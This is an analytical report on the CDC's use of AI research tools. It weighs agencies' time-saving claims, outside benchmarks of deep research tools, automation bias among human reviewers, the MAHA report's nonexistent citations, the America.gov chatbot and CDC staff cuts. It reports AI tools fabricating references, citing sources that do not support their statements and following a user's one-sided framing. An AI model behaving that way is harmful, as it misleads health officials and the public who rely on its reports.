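The CDC's estimate comes to about five minutes saved per person each week, much less than other agencies report. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, more than 95,000 users of an internal AI tool report saving two to three hours a week, according to *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026) in FedTech, a magazine run by a technology vendor. Patrick Newbold, chief information officer at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, told a public health summit that staff there each save about 5.5 hours a week, MeriTalk reported.

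The CDC's estimate is cautious compared with CMS's. The two agencies are in the same department, and CMS staff are unlikely to save almost 70 times as much from broadly similar tools. Most of the gap probably comes from how the agencies measured the savings and whom they counted. Newbold's figures are also hard to reconcile. CMS surveyed 6,900 employees and contractors, and 80 per cent said they used AI every week. If those 5,520 people each saved 5.5 hours, the total would be over 30,000 hours a week, but Newbold put it at 11,000.

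Newbold has since questioned whether the share of staff using AI is the right measure. At another conference in September 2026, Newbold said that CMS was now "leading with outcomes" and that it was good if AI happened to help achieve them, according to FedScoop's *Top CMS tech official says agency is shifting focus from AI usage* (2026). Usage still mattered, but it did not show whether the people the agency serves were better off. The same criticism applies to the CDC's chatbot study, because its savings estimate is essentially usage multiplied by a benchmark.

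Changing the measure is harder than announcing the change. CMS tracks its technology goals in an internal forum called Tech Pulse, and Newbold's example was moving to several cloud providers by the end of the fiscal year. This is a technology department target, and patients would not notice whether it was met. The Department of Defense has a similar problem on a larger scale. Rogelberg (2026) reported that its use of AI was surging, while the quality of the resulting work was still uncertain.

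Newbold also worried about costs once the government's discounted AI deals end. If the estimated benefits stayed the same, the CDC's chatbot would stop paying for itself if its cost rose from $59 to about $370 per user.

There are better measures than usage data. CMS used a custom AI tool to help answer hospitals' questions about a quality measure for sepsis care. Turnaround time fell by 35 per cent, according to CMS's contractor, Mathematica, in *How CMS used AI to cut hospital inquiry turnaround time by 35%*. Mathematica was reporting on its own work, and other changes could have contributed, but hospitals would at least notice a faster answer. OpenAI's training material also advises customers to survey staff after 60 to 90 days about the hours they save and to connect those savings to business results.

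Faster work is not necessarily more accurate. The company Nava built a chatbot that helps caseworkers find public benefits for their clients, and Chen, Esposito and colleagues evaluated whether it made the caseworkers' answers more accurate. They reported meaningful improvements, particularly for newer staff. Some of the researchers work for Nava, but others are at Georgetown University and Cornell Tech, and they published a detailed report under their own names.

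The CDC could do something similar with Deep Research. For each of 60 routine research requests, it could toss a coin to decide whether staff may use the tool. Staff would record all their time, including review, and specialists would grade the reports without knowing which involved AI. At three and a half hours each, the requests would take about 210 hours without the tool, but staff would have to do most of that work anyway.

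## What independent experiments show about deep research tools

Outside researchers have mostly given several tools the same questions and compared the answers with a list of sources chosen by experts or with written criteria, which is a simpler design than a randomised trial. They check whether a tool misses sources, cites sources that do not exist, cites real sources that do not support its statements, or reaches wrong or one-sided conclusions.

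Few of the questions used to test deep research tools come from public health. The UK Health Security Agency has built a public health test, PubHealthBench, but it measures a language model's knowledge and not its ability to search, which a deep research tool also needs. The closest evidence therefore comes from medicine and law, and some of it is about ordinary chatbots with web search rather than deep research tools.

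### Recall and citation precision

Recall is the share of relevant sources that a tool finds. Citation precision is the share of its citations that support the statements beside them.

Suppose 20 studies have measured how well measles vaccine works after exposure. A short report cites five of them, once each, and every citation supports the sentence it is attached to. Its citation precision is 100 per cent, but its recall is 25 per cent, and the 15 missing studies might contradict those five. A longer report cites 18 of the 20, so its recall is 90 per cent. But only 24 of its 40 citations support what it states, so its citation precision is 60 per cent.

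An epidemiologist who clicked on every link in the short report would find nothing wrong with it, because checking citations can reveal low precision but not low recall. Someone would have to search again to find what the report missed.

Legal research tools show the same split, but in their "yes" answers rather than their citations. Afane and colleagues asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a state had a particular unemployment insurance provision. Westlaw AI found 91 per cent of the provisions on the official list, but only half of its "yes" answers were right, so a legislator relying on it would believe in laws that do not exist. Lexis+ AI was right in 69 per cent of its "yes" answers but found just 29 per cent of the provisions, so a legislator relying on it would overlook most of them. Despite these different errors, the tools' overall accuracy was similar, at 58 per cent for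 Westlaw AI and 64 per cent for Lexis+ AI.

STARA, a specialised system that some of the same researchers helped develop, works through each state's full unemployment insurance code. Its accuracy was 83 per cent, rising to 92 per cent after the team corrected mistakes in the official list. But the team focused those corrections on STARA's apparent errors, so some of the commercial tools' "wrong" answers may also have been right.

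### Sources the tools miss

The clearest medical evidence on missed sources comes from a US National Institutes of Health study, *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026). Liu, Jin and colleagues took 20 questions from new reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous systematic reviews. In July 2026 they posed as a patient, a clinician and a researcher, and put each question to three chatbots four times in each role, producing 720 answers. They compared the studies in each answer with those the Cochrane reviewers had included.

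GPT-5.5 found 63 per cent of the included studies on average, Claude Sonnet 5 found 37 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 17 per cent. Repeating the question turned up more studies, but the 36 answers to each question combined still missed 114 of the 442.

The chatbots were more likely to miss smaller studies. Each doubling in the number of participants raised the odds that a chatbot would find a study by 50 per cent, so a trial with 400 people had more than twice the odds of being found as one with 100. This is a problem for public health questions where the best evidence is a handful of small studies.

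These chatbots could search the web, but the researchers did not use their deep research modes, which search for longer and might find more. ChatGPT's deep research mode did no better in two smaller tests, though each covered only one topic. In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, a 2025 test on dental implants, reviewers found 23 relevant articles by hand. The tool selected 13 articles, including 11 of the 23, a recall of 48 per cent. The other two were "irrelevant and nonexistent". The tool took 19 minutes, while the two reviewers took 13 and 15 hours.

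The other, more recent test used GPT-5. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* (Parkington, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with trained reviewers on a review of virtual reality exercise games for depression. In the preliminary search, Deep Research found two of eight relevant reviews. People ran the main literature search because the team did not consider ChatGPT's searches complete or reproducible enough. Deep Research did much better once people had supplied the articles. It was the best of three ChatGPT modes at screening full texts, summarising articles and writing the narrative synthesis.

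Searching in many steps seems to help. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) measured what share of the papers on researchers' own reference lists a system could find. A plain database search never found more than about 15 per cent. Deep research methods found over 80 per cent, but only when their first 10,000 results were counted. One of the better methods found just 18 per cent in its first 100 results, so many of the relevant papers were too far down the list for anyone to read.

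The newest results for commercial deep research products come from the Chinese company Meituan, which tested three of them against its own, LongCat. In its *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), it used three public benchmarks (sets of test tasks with a scoring method) and one of its own. Two of the public ones are the most useful here. DeepResearch Bench II has 132 tasks and 9,430 criteria drawn from articles by experts. Its "information recall" is the share of the required facts that appear in the report. ResearchRubrics has 101 tasks with criteria written by experts, some of which concern citations. AI models did the scoring, and the table gives the results in per cent:

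| Tool and model | Information recall | Presentation | Citation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 42 | 87 | 64 |
| Claude (Opus 5) | 44 | 81 | 67 |
| Gemini (3.7 Flash) | 42 | 85 | 33 |
| LongCat | 46 | 83 | 65 |

All four products scored about twice as high for presentation as for recall. A reader who judges a report by its structure and clarity will therefore tend to overestimate how much it covers.

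Low recall does not always mean that a tool researched poorly, because an expert's article contains facts that another competent expert might leave out, and human reference lists have gaps too. Meituan has an interest in LongCat's score, but that does not explain why its own product also missed more than half of the facts.

Users can make up for some of this by naming sources they already know. *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis* describes a test in which four tools wrote a review of oculomics, the study of what the eye reveals about general health. The tools were inconsistent about including landmark papers, and the researchers then added a list of essential papers to the prompt. The test took place in early 2025 with models that have since been replaced, but adding such a list takes little effort and would still make sense for an epidemiologist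 who knows the field.

### Sources that do not exist

Fabricated sources are the error that has attracted the most attention and declined most clearly. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the links in reports that tools from 2025 wrote in answer to 100 research questions. They counted a link as fabricated if it did not work and the Internet Archive had never saved a copy of the page.

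By this measure, OpenAI's Deep Research fabricated 3.5 per cent of its links, and Google's, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, fabricated 13.3 per cent. OpenAI's reports had about 41 links each, so a typical one contained one or two fabricated links. Google's had 113, of which about 15 were fabricated. Another 6.6 per cent of OpenAI's links led to pages that had gone offline. The Internet Archive does not save every page, so a few of the links counted as fabricated may have been real.

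Newer models do better when they can search. Liu and colleagues could not trace 23 of the roughly 7,700 citations in the NIH test to any real publication, and all 23 came from Claude Sonnet 5. Another 3 per cent had a wrong detail, such as the year or the lead author, but still led to a real study. Parkington and colleagues looked for fabricated study content in ChatGPT's work and found none.

The risk is higher when a model has little to find or doesn't search. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5 with web search on four cardiology topics. ChatGPT-5 invented references when asked for long lists on emerging topics. A health department researching a new virus might easily make the same request.

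In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked GPT-5.5, with search turned off, for 20 references related to each of 1,000 papers. They looked for the references in bibliographic databases and found no acceptable match for 12 per cent, or 7 per cent when the model spent longer reasoning. Some of the unmatched references may still exist, but the contrast with the NIH test suggests that users should check that the tool has searched.

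Software can do much of the checking for this kind of error. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line program that tests whether a link works and whether the page ever existed. When three chatbots could use it while they wrote, the share of confirmed broken links in their final answers fell below 1 per cent. The program could not classify another 10 to 20 per cent of links, often because a site blocked automated visits or had a paywall. A health department could run a similar check before an expert reads the report, so the expert would have more time to look for errors that a link checker can't find.

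### Real sources that do not support the claim

A citation's link can work even if the page doesn't support the claim. Suppose the measles table lists Arizona as requiring schools to exclude unvaccinated students for 21 days, and the link leads to a real state web page that mentions exclusion but doesn't specify for how long. The citation looks official, so a reviewer has to read the page to see the problem.

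*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five deep research tools and several AI search engines on 303 questions in August 2025. The researchers split each answer into separate statements, downloaded the cited pages and had an AI model judge whether each page supported the statement. The AI model judged that 79 per cent of citations from ChatGPT's deep research mode (labelled GPT-5 in the study) supported their statements. The figures were 72 per cent for You.com, 62 per cent for Microsoft's Copilot, 58 per cent for Perplexity and 50 per cent for Gemini, although the text of the study gives 40 per cent for Gemini.

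Even ChatGPT's reports, which had the best result, need a lot of checking. They averaged about 142 statements and nearly 200 citations, so about 40 citations in a typical report did not support the statement beside them.

The test also suggests that a longer run leaves fewer statements unsupported. When GPT-5 answered the same questions using ordinary web search, 59 per cent of its relevant statements had no support in any source it listed, compared with 12.5 per cent in deep research mode. Only 31 per cent of its citations in ordinary web search supported their statements. Meituan saw a similar effect when it replaced a simple cycle of searching and writing in its own system with a team of planning, research and editing agents. With the same model, the average score on three benchmarks rose from 47 to 58. Switching to a newer model then added only four points.

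More recent tests suggest the gap between products remains wide. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had nine systems write reports on 40 tasks and scored the reports on evidence quality and other criteria. ChatGPT, now running on GPT-6, scored 86 out of 100 for evidence, Claude with Opus 5 scored 70 and Gemini with 3.7 Flash scored 46. Some of the researchers work at Meituan, whose LongCat came second overall. Gemini was also well behind on citation quality in Meituan's own report.

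The CDC's guidance treats deep research tools as one class, but their success rates differ so much that the rate for OpenAI's product is a poor basis for predicting another's.

All these scores depend on AI judges, which are unreliable at checking evidence. In DeepTRACE, the judge agreed only moderately with human annotators. Perplexity's results are also hard to reconcile, because 97.5 per cent of its relevant statements supposedly had no support, even though most of its citations were accurate. In CompareDR, the AI judge and human raters agreed on which of two reports had better evidence only 59 per cent of the time. *DeepFact* (2026) compared automatic fact-checkers, and the best was right 83 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the best existing deep research agent and 59 per cent for the best traditional method. A difference of a few points between products is therefore weak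 evidence that one is better.

### Wrong and one-sided conclusions

A statement can be wrong even if its citation supports it, so some researchers check statements against the wider web. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) used an AI agent to do this for reports from eight commercial tools. The share of statements the agent could confirm ranged from 59 per cent for Perplexity to 77 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In an average report from OpenAI's Deep Research, it confirmed 35 of 46 statements, judged about three to be wrong and could not settle the other eight. Unsettled statements may be true, but a careful reviewer would have to check them.

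One-sidedness is harder to notice because every sentence may be accurate. More than half of the DeepTRACE questions were about public controversies, and many leaned towards one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Narayanan Venkit and colleagues counted an answer as one-sided if it did not include points both for and against the view in the question. ChatGPT's deep research mode gave one-sided answers in 55 per cent of cases, Gemini in 80 per cent and Copilot in 95 per cent. The researchers also describe ChatGPT following the user's framing when asked about the same debate from opposite sides.

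An epidemiologist who asks a tool why school vaccination rules fail to raise coverage may therefore get a long, well-cited report on how the rules fail. Asking what effect the rules have on coverage is safer. Asking both why the rules fail and why they work, then comparing the two reports, is also safer and takes little extra staff time.

The figures for one-sidedness are more than a year old, and CompareDR, the newest test, did not measure it. CompareDR did score reasoning, giving ChatGPT 75, Claude 52 and LongCat 83. These scores come from comparing the reports with each other, so 75 does not mean that 75 per cent of the reasoning was sound. The product with the best evidence did not score highest for reasoning.

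Readers without specialist knowledge may not notice such weaknesses. According to *Deep Research Agents*, a 2026 overview of medical uses, non-experts could hardly distinguish OpenAI's review of oculomics from one written by a person. The researchers had to supply the landmark papers for that review.

### How the CDC's conditions hold up

The CDC's best-supported condition is that deep research should not replace a full literature review. Every medical comparison found large gaps, including those with models from 2026. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a scoping review from October 2026, reports that language models can write search queries but cannot yet run the search or screen the results reliably enough on their own. A department that needs all the evidence, for example to change a treatment recommendation, should have a librarian search the databases and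 use the tool to look for anything the librarian missed. In the cardiology test, only 42 per cent of the clinical studies overlapped between ChatGPT-5's lists and the published systematic reviews, and experts rated about 90 per cent of ChatGPT-5's references as relevant. Each method could therefore find useful studies that the other missed.

The warning about reproducibility also holds. Liu and colleagues measured how much the sets of included studies overlapped when they asked a chatbot the same question again. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, GPT-5.5 scored 0.80, Claude 0.61 and Gemini 0.56. Two runs would score 0.80 if each found nine studies and they had eight in common. Such differences hardly matter for background reading, but they would matter for a published rate or a count of studies.

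The evidence for using open sources is more mixed. After adjusting for size, age and citations, Liu and colleagues found no clear sign that chatbots were more likely to find freely available studies. Titles and abstracts are usually public even when the article is not, so a tool can find a study without having access to the full text. It may then describe the study from the abstract, which may leave out the exceptions. A department could have its reviewer open the full text of any study that affects the conclusion, rather than avoid every topic with paywalled research.

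There is little evidence that a narrow scope makes answers more accurate. Some of Lexis+ AI's answers changed when it covered three states at a time instead of all of them, but Afane and colleagues describe its overall accuracy as comparable. The evidence for careful wording is also weak. Di Febo and colleagues tried four ways of phrasing each cardiology question and found no significant effect on the relevance of the results. But all four phrasings were clear, so the test does not contradict the CDC's warning about vague prompts. In the NIH test, recall was 43 per cent when users introduced themselves as evidence researchers and 36 per cent when they introduced themselves as patients. A line about the user's role is therefore worth adding, but choosing a different product made a far larger difference.

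The condition on tight deadlines may now be too strict for finding references. A health officer with two hours cannot verify a long report, but could ask for ten references, open them all and use the good ones. The free version of ChatGPT-5 did well at this in the cardiology test, without deep research. The officer would have to treat the list as incomplete, but the same is true of results from an ordinary search engine, which is still useful when time is short.

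There is hardly any independent evidence for several of the tasks the CDC recommends. None of these experiments tested whether a tool's first draft of a strategic plan, health advisory or community health assessment saved work or led to a better final version. Emerging health threats, another recommended use, may be one of the tools' weaker areas. ChatGPT-5 fabricated references on emerging topics. In *DeepER-Med* (2026), only about a third of the studies OpenAI's Deep Research retrieved were from the previous five years, compared with 45 per cent for the research team's own system.

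### The 94 per cent figure under stricter scoring

The CDC's 94 per cent success rate is plausible if "successful" means that the report answered the request and was useful. In Meituan's tests, ChatGPT met 84 per cent of the prompts' explicit requirements and 87 per cent of the presentation criteria. Those tasks were demanding, with many criteria each, and a staff member asking for a summary of familiar material would probably be easier to satisfy.

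The CDC's figure of 94 per cent is not plausible as a rate of error-free reports. The OpenAI tool in DeepResearchEval was probably of the same generation as the one the CDC tested. Its reports averaged about three wrong statements out of 46, so about 94 per cent of its statements were not shown to be wrong, which happens to match the CDC's figure. But if the errors were spread at random, only about 6 per cent of the reports would contain none. Errors probably cluster in the harder reports, so the real share of error-free reports would be higher, though still far below 94 per cent.

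A standard that also required completeness would be even harder to meet, because versions of the tool newer than the CDC's left out more than half of the facts that experts included. Health departments don't need every report to be complete, but the CDC recommends the tool for legal scans, where leaving out one state can spoil the result.

The CDC could test its own reports without running a new study. If it saved its prompts and outputs, as it advises health departments to do, specialists could draw 50 of the successful reports at random and check five statements in each against the cited source. At five minutes per statement, this would take about 21 hours. They could also note any important missing sources, which would take longer but would check for the error that outside researchers have found most often.

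## Whether human review catches the errors

The CDC's guidance for health departments rests on the argument that deep research tools make mistakes, but the remaining risk is acceptable because a qualified person checks every output. Independent tests confirm that the tools make mistakes. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on whether a qualified person actually checks the outputs and how many errors that person misses.

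In one test, reports by OpenAI's Deep Research contained about three wrong statements on average. A reviewer with a 90 per cent chance of catching each error would catch all of them in 73 per cent of reports with three errors, but that share would fall to one in eight if the chance were 50 per cent. The CDC has not published how often its own reviewers catch errors, so the best evidence comes from experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong answer.

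### Doctors who received planted errors

A randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and so should have been good reviewers. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). About 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research. The researchers gave one group correct suggestions and inserted serious errors into the other group's suggestions for three of the six cases.

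Diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3 per cent in the group with the planted errors and 84.9 per cent in the other group, according to Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation. Patel puts the difference at 14 percentage points, but the two averages are 11.6 points apart, so the larger figure probably reflects a statistical adjustment. The gap was wider for the physicians' first-choice diagnosis, at 18.3 points. If the three altered cases account for the whole 11.6 points, accuracy on those cases was about 23 points lower.

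The trial was small, and it compared bad advice with good advice, so some of the gap could be due to the good advice helping. A larger experiment with 223 health professionals addressed this problem by also measuring their accuracy without AI. According to the 2026 review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice pushed their accuracy well below the unaided level.

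Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

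### What the reviewer looks at

These doctors were using AI advice to make diagnoses, whereas the CDC wants reviewers to check finished text against its sources. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested a task much closer to the CDC's in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They gave 162 members of the public tables of facts that an AI system had extracted from science articles, and asked them to mark each of 15 answers as correct or incorrect. On average, 30 per cent were wrong.

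The researchers divided the participants at random into three groups of 54. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, which a search program had copied from it. The last group saw an explanation from the same AI model that had produced the answers. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, but they told participants that a different AI had checked it. The published averages imply these error rates:

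| What the reviewer saw | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 26% | 9% | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs from the article | 19% | 16% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 60% | 2% | 25 seconds |

People who saw the AI explanation worked fastest and missed more than half of the errors, yet they were as confident in their judgements as the other groups. They also reported more trust in the AI that had produced the answers. The explanation impaired error detection mainly for answers that combined information from several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to an animal, which deep research tools are supposed to be good at producing.

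An epidemiologist who checks the measles table by asking a chatbot to confirm each entry would be in much the same position as the group with the explanations. Reading the statute is slower but catches far more errors. Even people who had the full article accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers, and that figure excludes those who never opened it, because Irons and colleagues removed their responses.

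### Reasons to expect better from professionals

The participants in Irons and colleagues' study were paid volunteers with no stake in the answers. An epidemiologist whose name goes on a legislative briefing has good reason to be careful, and some evidence suggests that having a stake matters.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. In all four studies without it, experts did tasks from their own field. Where experts did show the bias on realistic tasks, it was much weaker. Five of the nine studies that found the bias tested online workers on subjects they knew nothing about, and these workers earn more by finishing quickly.

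In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of cases, and members of the general public did so in 9.0 per cent. Both rates are far lower than those in the medical experiments. One likely reason is that participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's.

Doctors also do well when they check notes about their own patients. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in healthcare, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians each edited that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the false entry.

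These results are encouraging, but checking a medical note is easier than checking a deep research report. A doctor has seen the patient or has the record at hand, so they can notice an invented splint. Someone reviewing a report on five states' exemption laws may never have read any of the statutes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

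Omissions are hard even for doctors to catch, because a reviewer has to think of something that is not on the page. The emergency department audit found six omissions in the AI drafts. Of the notes that the six physicians had written without AI, 58 per cent left out the same item. This suggests that most of the omissions were unimportant, but it also means that the physicians could not be relied on to add the missing items. Deep research tools omit relevant material much more often than they invent material.

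### How to make review work better

Training alone is not a solution, as the trial in Pakistan found. Changing the way people review looks more promising.

One way to reduce over-reliance on a tool, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), is to have reviewers reach their own answer before they see the tool's. For the measles table, a reviewer could read Arizona's rule and write down whether exclusion is optional before looking at the tool's entry. This takes longer, so a department might do it only for the entries legislators will care about most.

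Another way to improve review is to make errors easy to check and correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. People corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. A reviewer should therefore see the source passage beside each statement and be able to edit the statement there. The passage should come directly from the source, because a model can misquote a statute as well as misread it.

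A health department can also measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. Before the review, a colleague could change three entries in each of ten tables and keep a list of the changes, then correct any that remain afterward. If reviewers find 24 of the 30 planted errors, they probably miss about a fifth of similar errors that the tool makes. This takes little work, and it would replace an assumption in the CDC's guidance with a measured rate.

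### The report that cited studies that do not exist

In May 2025 the CDC's parent department very publicly failed to check a report properly. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., presented the 68-page report on chronic disease in children at the White House on 22 May. It came from the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission and cited more than 500 studies.

A week later, the news outlet NOTUS reported that seven of those studies did not exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes was listed as first author of an article on anxiety in adolescents. Keyes does research in this field, but told NOTUS that the article was "not a real paper that I or my colleagues were involved with". The other problem citations concerned children's screen time and medication, according to Michigan Public's *White House acknowledges problems in RFK Jr.'s 'Make America Healthy Again' report* (2025).

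The report also misdescribed studies that do exist, which a link checker would not catch. It cited Mariana Figueiro's research on screens and children's sleep, but she said that the study was done with college students and that the report named the wrong journal. Fortune (2025) reported that a review of antidepressants had not covered psychotherapy, according to its author.

HHS played down the problem. Its spokesman, Andrew Nixon, said that "minor citation and formatting errors" had been corrected and called the report "historic and transformative". The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, spoke of "formatting issues". Neither is a reasonable description of citing an article that nobody wrote. CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations* quotes Georges Benjamin, then executive director of the American Public Health Association, as saying the whole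 report should be "junked". The seven invented studies made up less than 1.5 per cent of its references.

The White House replaced all seven false references on the day of the story. Kennard and Manto (2025) reported in *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* that two of the new references were real studies by the researchers named in the false ones, and five were completely different. Tuquero (2025) found in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report* that the new version also reworded some of the findings. Other findings apparently stayed the same and were given a new source, whereas research normally starts with the sources and draws findings from them.

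The hurried corrections also introduced new errors, according to *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report* (Dyer, 2025, *BMJ*). The White House noted its changes at first, but Law360 reported that updated versions had no correction notes, so readers could not tell what had changed.

Nobody has confirmed that AI produced the false citations, and Leavitt declined to say whether the commission had used it, but fairly strong circumstantial evidence makes AI use likely. The Washington Post found that several citations appeared to be AI-generated, and Law360 also points to formatting markers in the text. Experts told Tuquero that invented titles and misdescribed studies are typical of generative AI. People make mistakes in references too, but they rarely invent a plausible title and attribute it to a real specialist. It is unclear which tool the commission might have used, whether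 it generated any of the text, and who reviewed the report before publication.

The case is relevant to human review whether or not AI was involved, because whatever checking took place missed the errors. A random check of 50 of 500 references would have had only about a 52 per cent chance of finding even one of the seven faulty ones. Searching for every title, at a minute each, would have taken a little over eight hours and probably found them all.

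The CDC's guidance came out ten months after the MAHA report, so the report does not test it. Still, reviewers face similar pressures when a powerful official has already set the launch date. The CDC warns against using deep research when there is too little time for verification, but a reviewer can follow that advice only if someone is willing to delay the report.

### A government chatbot with no reviewer

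Some output from government AI reaches the public without expert review. On 29 September 2026, President Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot built with help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026). It answers questions immediately, so no one has time to check the text first.

Céline Gounder, an epidemiologist and infectious disease specialist who is CBS News's medical correspondent, asked the America.gov chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* reported the next day that it got some things right and others wrong. A parent who received a wrong answer about a vaccine would have had to notice the error without help. On the day of the launch, Kennedy said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed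 than any doctor in the country".

According to the website, its chatbot answers "only from official government sources", and its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC. This restriction probably reduces the risk of invented sources, but it also makes the chatbot depend on how carefully the agencies check their own publications. For a week, for example, the MAHA report, an official government source, cited seven studies that did not exist.

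The chatbot's behaviour also changed quickly: it first contradicted Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, then stopped answering certain political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Lotz (2026) found in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that the chatbot answered some users but refused others. Gounder's health questions might therefore have produced different results a week later, or for someone else on the same day.

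The America.gov and MAHA report cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, because journalists tend to test contested subjects and examine prominent documents, and nobody hears about false citations that reviewers delete before publication. Even if a chatbot answered all 37 questions correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 8 per cent. A single case can show that a particular failure is possible, and sometimes which check would have prevented it, such as a search for each title cited in the MAHA report.

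### Fewer people to do the checking

The CDC has lost many of the people who could review AI output. Its active civil service workforce fell 30 per cent, from 12,705 in March 2025 to an estimated 8,895 in May 2026, according to data from its workers' union (95.5 WSB, *CDC worker union releases data revealing decline in staffing*, 2026). Attrition across the federal government was 19.4 per cent over the same period. The union opposes the cuts, but its figures are specific enough that HHS could dispute them.

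CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency* reported that the CDC had lost 3,810 working employees, of whom 3,539 had left and 271 were on paid leave and not allowed to work. The union attributes 572 of the departures to layoffs, which implies that almost 3,000 people left in other ways, such as retirement and resignation. The retirements matter for review because people close to retirement tend to have the most experience.

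The losses are very uneven. At least 18 of the 135 divisions that the union tracks, and 79 of 556 branches, have no staff left. ABC News' *CDC's new director is pressed to do something about its zombie programs* (2026) lists several programmes that still have money from Congress but few or no people to do the work:

- Alzheimer's disease, with $41 million this year
- the Office on Smoking and Health, with $246 million
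- epilepsy
- data collection on sickle cell disease
- rape prevention

In October 2025 the CDC also dismissed about 600 people, including staff who worked on health statistics and chronic disease, according to Michigan Public (2025). It had sent more than 1,300 notices but withdrew about 700 a day later, GovExec (2025) reported. The administration has reversed some other cuts, including those at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health and at laboratories that test for sexually transmitted diseases.

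The CDC hired 95 people between January and July 2026, equal to 16.5 per cent of the number it laid off, according to the union's analysis in ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026). The share falls to about 11 per cent if the employees on paid leave are counted as laid off. HHS replied that the CDC "continues to deliver on its critical public health responsibilities" and is hiring strategically. Contractors are doing some of the work.

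On a favourable reading, AI can relieve the remaining staff. Kennedy wants the department to do "a lot more with less". FedScoop reported that at least two entries in the HHS inventory, both from the department's Office for Civil Rights, list a limited workforce as a reason for using AI. The office is piloting ChatGPT and Copilot to address "staffing shortages". The CDC may have other aims for the AI projects it listed, but with 30 per cent fewer people, it has a use for anything that saves time.

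On research tasks, an AI tool could save enough time to make up for a 30 per cent loss of staff. It would have to save 72 minutes on a four-hour task. If prompting takes 15 minutes and 6 per cent of reports have to be redone by hand, review can take up to about two hours and 20 minutes. Reviewing many summaries of familiar material should take well under that. Most CDC work is not web research, though, so the tool could not replace 30 per cent of the agency's total working time.

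On a less favourable reading, AI produces more text for fewer experts to check. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told FedScoop that AI cannot replace all human decisions, especially during "breakneck downsizing". Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings said the staffing problem was perhaps of the government's "own making". Neither was talking specifically about the CDC, and nobody has published data on whether its reviews have become shorter or less careful since the cuts.

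The right reading probably depends on the unit. A team that still has its specialists can draft faster with AI and spend some of the saved time checking, but time saved elsewhere cannot replace specialists a team has lost. An influenza epidemiologist with time to spare may not notice that a report on epilepsy omits the most important study. Experience made a large difference in the radiology experiment, and the only physician to miss the invented splint was the most junior.

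The CDC's own condition of expert validation still applies to programmes that have lost their staff. If the CDC no longer has anyone working on epilepsy, for example, it should find a reviewer outside the agency before using the tool on that subject, or not use it.

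## What field results show in outbreak detection and forecasting

The CDC's strategy also promises faster disease detection. The CDC's main examples are TowerScout, which finds cooling towers in aerial images; a program that sorts news articles; software that looks for anomalies in emergency department data; and FluSight, a yearly influenza forecasting challenge. The evidence here is better than for research reports, because researchers can compare a program's output with real cooling towers or hospital admissions.

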